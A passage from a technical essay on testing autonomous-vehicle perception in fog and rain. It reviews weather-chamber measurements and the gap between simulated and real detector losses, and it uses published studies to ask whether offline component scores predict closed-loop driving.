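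Test tracks and weather chambers produce fog or rain on demand, and the car's real sensors record it. The setting on the control panel is not always what falls from the nozzles. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at two European facilities, in millimetres per hour:

| Facility | Set | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
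| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

Artificial rain can match the intensity of natural rain but have drops of the wrong size and speed. Xia and colleagues found that their own facility produced many small, slow drops, possibly because the spray broke up. They also measured rainfall at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m. At the "drizzle" setting, average rainfall along six parallel paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour, so moving the car sideways by a metre or two could more than double the rain falling on it. They describe an earlier experiment in which a lidar lost points as artificial rain grew heavier but recovered some at 120 mm per hour. The earlier researchers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles.

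Xia and colleagues propose a way to choose the best path. At each location along a path, they compare the sizes and speeds of the drops with those in natural rain of similar strength, using a library of over 10,000 one-minute samples. They then average the rainfall along the path, giving more weight to locations with realistic drops. Finally, they check whether a lidar pointed at a dummy 20 m away receives as many points, and as strong a reflection, as it did in real rain. One of the two best paths corresponded to 11.54 ± 0.31 mm per hour of natural rain.

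The uncertainty range is narrower than it should be. The method starts from the variation in rainfall along the path and widens it when the drops or the lidar readings look unrealistic, so perfectly even rain with entirely wrong drops would have an uncertainty of zero. The check against the lidar is more useful because it tests the quantity that matters for the detector.

Testing on winter roads exposes a vehicle to real snow, but testers can't control the conditions. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares its driverless taxis for snow. It reports tens of thousands of miles driven in snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra, along with closed-course tests on ice and large-scale simulation. This shows that a company with extensive simulation still tests its cars in real snow. However, the paper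 is the company's account of its own work, and it gives no failure rates and doesn't compare simulated with real performance. It also covers the whole vehicle, including heated and self-cleaning sensors, rather than the AI components alone.

### A practical validation

A few real conditions near the edge of the operating domain are enough to test the simulator where it matters most, so the car maker does not need 4,000 annotated images. For the fog requirement, the procedure could be as follows.

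1. Park the test car at marked positions and place dummies in different clothes 35 to 40 m away. Record them in clear air, then in real fog on several mornings, with an instrument that measures visibility. One morning is only one sample of fog, however many dummies are on the road.

2. Record the clear scene again on another day. Any change in the detector's results between the two clear recordings comes from something other than fog.

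3. Add simulated fog to the clear images at the visibility that the instrument measured.

4. Compare the images before the detector's scores. A black-and-white board at several distances shows whether the simulated contrast falls as fast as the real contrast, and a plain surface shows whether the noise matches.

5. Compare the detector's losses and its individual errors.

6. Correct the simulator, and repeat the comparison on foggy mornings that played no part in the correction.

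Suppose the detector finds 400 dummies in clear air. It loses 60 of them in real fog and 32 in simulated fog, with 24 lost in both. The simulation therefore predicts a loss of 8%, while the real loss is 15%. The gap is 7 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points by the paired formula for clear air and fog, so the simulator is clearly too mild.

The simulated and real tests both missed the same 24 dummies, far more than the five or so expected if the two sets of misses were unrelated. Three-quarters of the simulated failures also occurred in real conditions, so they are useful for an engineer to study. But the simulation reveals only 24 of the 60 real failures. The other 36 are worth examining because they may share a cause that the simulator omits, such as moisture on the lens.

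It is better to correct the errors found by measurement, such as the wrong contrast at 35 m or missing drops on the lens, and then check whether the simulated and real losses agree. Thickening the simulated fog until the detector loses 15% would match the total loss but leave its cause wrong, and the match might not hold at another visibility or with the next version of the detector.

Some gap between simulated and real performance will remain, and the car maker can allow for it in the pass mark. If the detection rate is at most 2 points lower in real fog than in simulated fog, with allowance for sampling error, the detector has to reach 97% in simulation to support a claim of 95% in real fog. If the gap could be as large as 6 points, even a perfect score in simulation would not support the claim, and the car maker would have to test the requirement in real fog.

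## Whether component results predict system behaviour

Even a test in real fog scores the detector on one image at a time, while a car acts on a stream of images and moves in response to them. Whether a missed detection does harm depends on how long it lasts and how the rest of the car responds. An average over separate images doesn't measure either factor, so a detector can cause a crash despite a good average or do no harm despite a bad one.

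### Steering errors that add up

Suppose a steering network turns the front wheels 1° too far left in every frame. A car with 2.8 m between its axles, driving at 20 km/h, is then about 10 cm off its path after one second, 40 cm after two and 1.5 m after four, because it keeps turning further from the right direction. If the network instead errs by 1° to the left and right in alternate frames, its mean absolute error is still 1°, but the car barely leaves its path.

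A good network steers back when the car drifts. If it corrects by 1° for every half metre off centre, the car with the constant error settles about half a metre to the left. But a careful human driver's recording contains few images from that far off centre, so an offline test barely checks this correction, which a perturbation may weaken.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues tested three steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed the offline test if its average error on the scenario's images was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

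| Network | Passed offline, failed driving | Failed offline, passed driving | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 40 | 1 | 49 |
| Chauffeur | 57 | 0 | 33 |
| Komanda | 53 | 1 | 36 |

In one scenario, the error was below 1° in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre. Of the 76 offline failures, 74 were also failures on the road, so failing offline reliably predicted failure on the road. Passing offline was weak evidence of acceptable driving, because the networks drove acceptably in 23% of the scenarios they had passed offline, compared with 17% of all scenarios.

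The comparison is somewhat uneven because it uses the average error offline, which can hide one badly taken bend, but the largest deviation while driving. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) cites a later replication with improved methods that found a closer relationship.

### Brief losses of an object

Whether a car brakes in time depends more on the pattern of missed detections than on their number. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car with a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object from frame to frame. The tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A detector that misses 5% of frames at random will almost never miss 14 in a row, but one that misses 14 consecutive frames out of 280 has the same 95% detection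 rate and causes a crash. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps between detections also affected collisions far more than the share of frames with a detection.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts missed detections into the braking they would demand. For a stationary pedestrian, the required deceleration is

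a = v² / [2(d − v·t)]

where v is the car's speed, d the distance at which it detects the pedestrian and t its reaction time. The car maker's city car, travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of half a second, needs 3.4 m/s² if it detects the pedestrian at 35 m. A wet road allows 3.5. If the detector loses the pedestrian for another half second, the car needs 4.6 m/s². On a dry road it still stops in time, but on the wet road it hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

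The car can also take longer to recover than the detector does. In highway simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 s, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 s late on average. The study concerns deliberate attacks, but a controller built this way would react the same way if fog caused the same gap in detection.

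A tracker can correct some detection errors by keeping track of an object through a gap of a few frames and discarding a false box that appears only once. Schreier and colleagues' simulated car acts only on objects that it has tracked for four frames in a row. At 20 frames per second, this removes brief false alarms but can delay the response to a new pedestrian by up to 0.2 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 m. If such a tracker did not bridge gaps and the detector missed every fourth frame, the tracker would never pass the pedestrian to the planner, even though the detection rate would be 75%.

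A second sensor can cover longer losses, as the radar does in the car maker's calculation, provided it does not miss the same pedestrians. Traffic can also make some losses harmless. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) gives the example of failing to detect a vehicle ahead that is driving faster than the car behind it.

### The same perturbations offline and on a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco checked how well offline results carry over to a full-size car, using two driving systems on a Volkswagen Passat. They applied 72 perturbations, 41 to camera images and 31 to lidar scans, although their results section counts 42 for the camera.

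The camera system is a small neural network, based on the earlier DAVE-2 design, that turns a single image directly into a steering command. The researchers trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the test street. The lidar system, Autoware Mini, has separate parts that group the lidar points into boxes, plan a path around them and steer along it. Its detector is a clustering algorithm rather than a trained model, so the lidar results may not hold for neural detectors.

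The tests had three stages:

1. Offline, the researchers altered a two-minute recording of 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans. They compared the outputs with the nominal outputs, so this stage tested prediction-preservation. For the camera, they measured the mean squared change and the largest change in steering. For the lidar, they measured the share of nominal boxes retained and how far those boxes moved.

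2. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they replayed recorded sensor data on the car's own computers and timed each perturbation.

3. On the road, the car drove at 20 km/h while a program altered the live data. The street was a public one with three bends, no lane markings, and parked cars partly blocking the lane. Each perturbation began at its highest level, and after a failure the researchers tried the next level down. They recorded how far the car got, how it failed and how far it strayed from a reference path. They also measured steering jitter (the average change between successive commands) for the camera system and the share of vehicles detected within 5 m for the lidar system.

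This came to 298 runs offline, 298 on the hardware and 119 on the road, plus 30 in a separate training trial.

### Why some weather could not be run live

The camera delivers 30 images per second and the lidar five scans, so a perturbation program has 33 ms to process each image and 200 ms for each scan. If it takes longer, the car receives outdated data. At 20 km/h the car travels 56 cm in 100 ms, so a crash might result from the delay instead of the simulated weather.

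Five camera perturbations exceeded the time limit, including fog (288 ms), photon noise (48 ms) and falling rain (40 ms). The study's rule excluded them from the driving tests, so its camera results do not cover driving in simulated fog, the condition in the car maker's requirement.

Two lidar snow models, which simulate how flakes scatter light, took 22 and 36 seconds per scan, so the researchers wrote fast approximations for live snow, rain and fog. These were based on the random removal of points described earlier and took less than 2 ms on average, but they don't match the strength of the slower models. In offline tests, the detector kept 77% of its boxes under the fast fog, compared with 95% and 88% under two physical fog models. The car crashed at all three levels of the fast fog, but that fog was harsher on this detector than either physical model. The fast snow was milder than the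 slow snow models, with 89% of boxes kept compared with 35% and 43%.

### Where the offline and road results disagree

According to the paper's table of results, 15 of the 36 camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 lidar perturbations tried on the road made the car fail at one or more severity levels. The offline results often did not indicate which perturbations would cause failures. The table below averages the offline figures over the severity levels.

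| Perturbation | Offline result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter (camera) | Squared change of 0.10 | Collision at level 5 of 5 |
| Raindrops (camera) | Squared change of 0.80 | Finished at level 5 |
| Uniform noise (lidar) | 94% of boxes kept | Collision at level 3 of 3 |
| Point thinning, version 1 (lidar) | 97% of boxes kept | Collisions at levels 2 and 3 |
| Point thinning, version 2 (lidar) | 74% of boxes kept | Finished at level 3 |

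The study appears to measure the steering wheel's angle in radians, so squared changes of 0.10 and 0.80 correspond to typical changes of 18° and 51°. The high-pass filter, which keeps edges and removes smooth areas, caused the smaller change, yet the car hit something after 96% of the route. Raindrops caused the larger change, and the car reached the end. A network that overreacts in both directions may do less harm than one with a small, steady bias, as in the example of the car that drifts to the left.

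Under uniform noise, which shifts the lidar points at random, the car crashed after about 10% of the route. The paper gives the noise level for this failure as 1 in the text but 3 in the table. The researchers saw vehicles vanish and reappear between frames during the lidar runs, and suspect this kept the planner from settling on a path. The offline measure also ignores new boxes, so it would have missed any false obstacles that the clustering algorithm detected on an empty road because of the noise.

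The results for the two versions of point thinning are harder to explain. Both remove lidar points, but the version that made the detector lose more boxes did not make the car drive worse. The patterns of removal may differ in a way that affects the planner, or the result may be due to chance. The car drove almost every setting only once, and a parked van or a burst of lidar noise from traffic could determine the result of a single run.

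Across all settings, failure on the road had a moderate rank correlation with offline steering error (0.56) and with lost lidar boxes (0.40). None of the five camera settings with the largest offline error was among the five with the highest failure rate, but this comparison is nearly meaningless because a setting driven once has a failure rate of either 0 or 100%, and more than 30 camera settings tie for the highest rate.

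The researchers acknowledge that they used one car and one route, that the steering network had trained on the same street, and that a closed-loop failure is hard to attribute to a single component. They trained in autumn and tested in winter, and the parked cars changed from day to day, which reduces the overlap between training and test conditions but does not remove it. The low speed probably made the car more tolerant of errors because it had more time to correct them. Neither system had a second sensor type to fall back on, and no run tested braking for a pedestrian. The study is good evidence that offline scores can mislead, but much weaker evidence about which perturbations are dangerous for another car.

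### Training on perturbed images

The researchers also trained the steering network further on a mixture of its original images and perturbed copies. They then tested both versions on the whole 450 m street, three times in each condition, with real disturbances instead of simulated ones. Both finished all three runs in normal conditions. The original network finished one of three runs on a wet road and none of the nine with mud on the windscreen, sun glare or raindrops. The retrained network finished all 12 of these runs.

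The difference between twelve successes and one is far too large to be due to chance, but three runs per condition are too few to conclude much about any one condition. Even 12 successes out of 12 gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 78% on the success rate in this mixture of conditions.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The retrained network had more training than the original, and it also kept closer to the reference path in normal conditions. A third network with the same extra training on unaltered images would have shown how much the perturbations contributed. The perturbations also included glare and raindrops, so these two conditions were not new to the retrained network.

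If the perturbations caused this result, it is encouraging, because many of them look nothing like real weather. A perturbation too crude for an acceptance test may still be useful in training.

### What closed-loop simulation adds

Simulators allow many more runs. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco tested the same type of steering network in two simulators, with 50 runs per perturbation in each. The table gives the share of runs in which the car reached the end.

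| Perturbation | Udacity simulator | Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |

The image alterations were the same, so the differences come from the simulated cars, the scenery or the separately trained networks. The researchers point to the cars, because one simulator models wheel friction and the other moves the car directly. The real Passat finished with snow and with changed contrast at the highest level, which matches one simulator's result for snow and the other's for contrast. More runs reduce the effect of chance but do not correct a simulator that responds differently from the real car.

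Further training on perturbed images also helped in simulation, raising the success rate in fog from 14% to 57%. The paper's largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, is probably a misprint, because its count of failures implies a success rate of about 50% before the training.

A simulator's scoring can also go wrong. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that implementation details dominated the comfort score in a widely used driving benchmark.

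### Evidence that component scores do predict

Schreier and colleagues found a much closer relationship than the road study did. They put 16 lidar detectors, one at a time, into an otherwise identical simulated car and drove 36 routes with each. Average precision had a correlation of 0.81 with the overall driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation with collisions to 0.955. Two measures based on how much the detector's errors changed the planned path had lower correlations, 0.65 and 0.77, although they seem more directly related to driving behaviour.

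These results are compatible with the Passat's because the road study compared perturbations of one system, whereas Schreier and colleagues compared detectors in unperturbed conditions. Their 16 detectors were eight designs, each taken halfway through training and at the end, and such a spread in quality tends to raise a correlation. They also calculated the detection scores from the same drives that produced the collisions. Scores from another car's recording would probably have predicted the collisions less well.

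For networks that output a path or a steering command, how well component results predict system behaviour depends heavily on the measure used. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compiled published results for driving programs. Across seven programs, distance from the human driver's path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop score. Across eight, an offline score that combines collisions, staying on the road and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90. With so few programs, both figures are rough.

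Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 variants of a driving model. They gave more weight to errors on images where the model was unsure. To measure this uncertainty, they ran the model several times with random parts switched off and measured how much the output varied. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, against 0.61 for the best earlier measure. Using several separately trained models to measure the uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.80. The method suits perturbation tests because it needs no extra annotations, but they did not test it on fog or noise.

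### What a component test is still good for

A component test is quick enough to reject weak candidates early. Schreier and colleagues' detection scores took about four minutes to calculate, while driving one detector around the routes took three days. Ul Haq and colleagues' results show that a clear failure in the component test is worth acting on. The engineer can also see what failed, which is often unclear after a crash in a closed-loop test.

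Offline testing can't establish that a component is safe for the road, and it should not be the only way of choosing which perturbations to try in the car. Selecting only the perturbations with the largest offline errors would have left the high-pass filter out of the test-street drives. A better test plan would include some perturbations that look mild offline, and would repeat each drive, including the unperturbed one, to measure how often the car fails by chance.

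### Measures over time

Several of the failures above would have been easier to predict from a sequence of outputs than from an average. For steering, averaging the signed error over a second or two separates a steady pull to the left from harmless jitter. For detection, the most important measures are the longest gap in an object's detections and how far away the object was when that gap ended.

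Boxes that shake cause a different problem. Schreier and colleagues' car estimates speed from the distance between an object's last two positions. At 20 frames per second, a box that jumps by 10 cm makes a parked car appear to move at 2 m/s. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, propose a Stability Index for such errors. It compares the detector's output for the same object in two consecutive frames, after removing the object's real movement:

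SI = SI_c × (SI_l + SI_e + SI_h) / 3

The index's four terms measure how steady a box's confidence, position, size and heading are, each from 0 to 1. A box that is always half a metre too far left scores 1 for position, while one that jumps from side to side scores less even if it is closer on average. Across the detectors tested, the index showed no evident correlation with average precision, so it adds information that average precision does not provide. It still has to be used with an accuracy measure and, like the flip probability in ImageNet-P, it may change little in response to one long failure.

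Measures of how much a model's output changes between video frames have to allow for the camera's movement. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that 30% of pixels changed class between frames of drone video when it compared the same position in both images, and 26% after it corrected for the drone's motion.

The perturbation must not flicker either. *PerturbationDrive* moves each drop gradually across the simulated lens and plays its rain and snow overlays as continuous video.

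The car maker could apply this to its fog requirement by recording the approach to each pedestrian at 50 km/h and adding fog to the whole sequence. The detector would pass an approach if it had found the pedestrian in four consecutive frames by the time the car was 35 m from the pedestrian. Each approach counts as one test, so the earlier calculations of how many pedestrians to test still apply. A recording is more trustworthy here than for steering, because the detector's outputs do not change where the car is until it first brakes. Up to then, the recorded images are the ones the detector would have received on the road. Once the car brakes, only a closed-loop test can show whether it stops.
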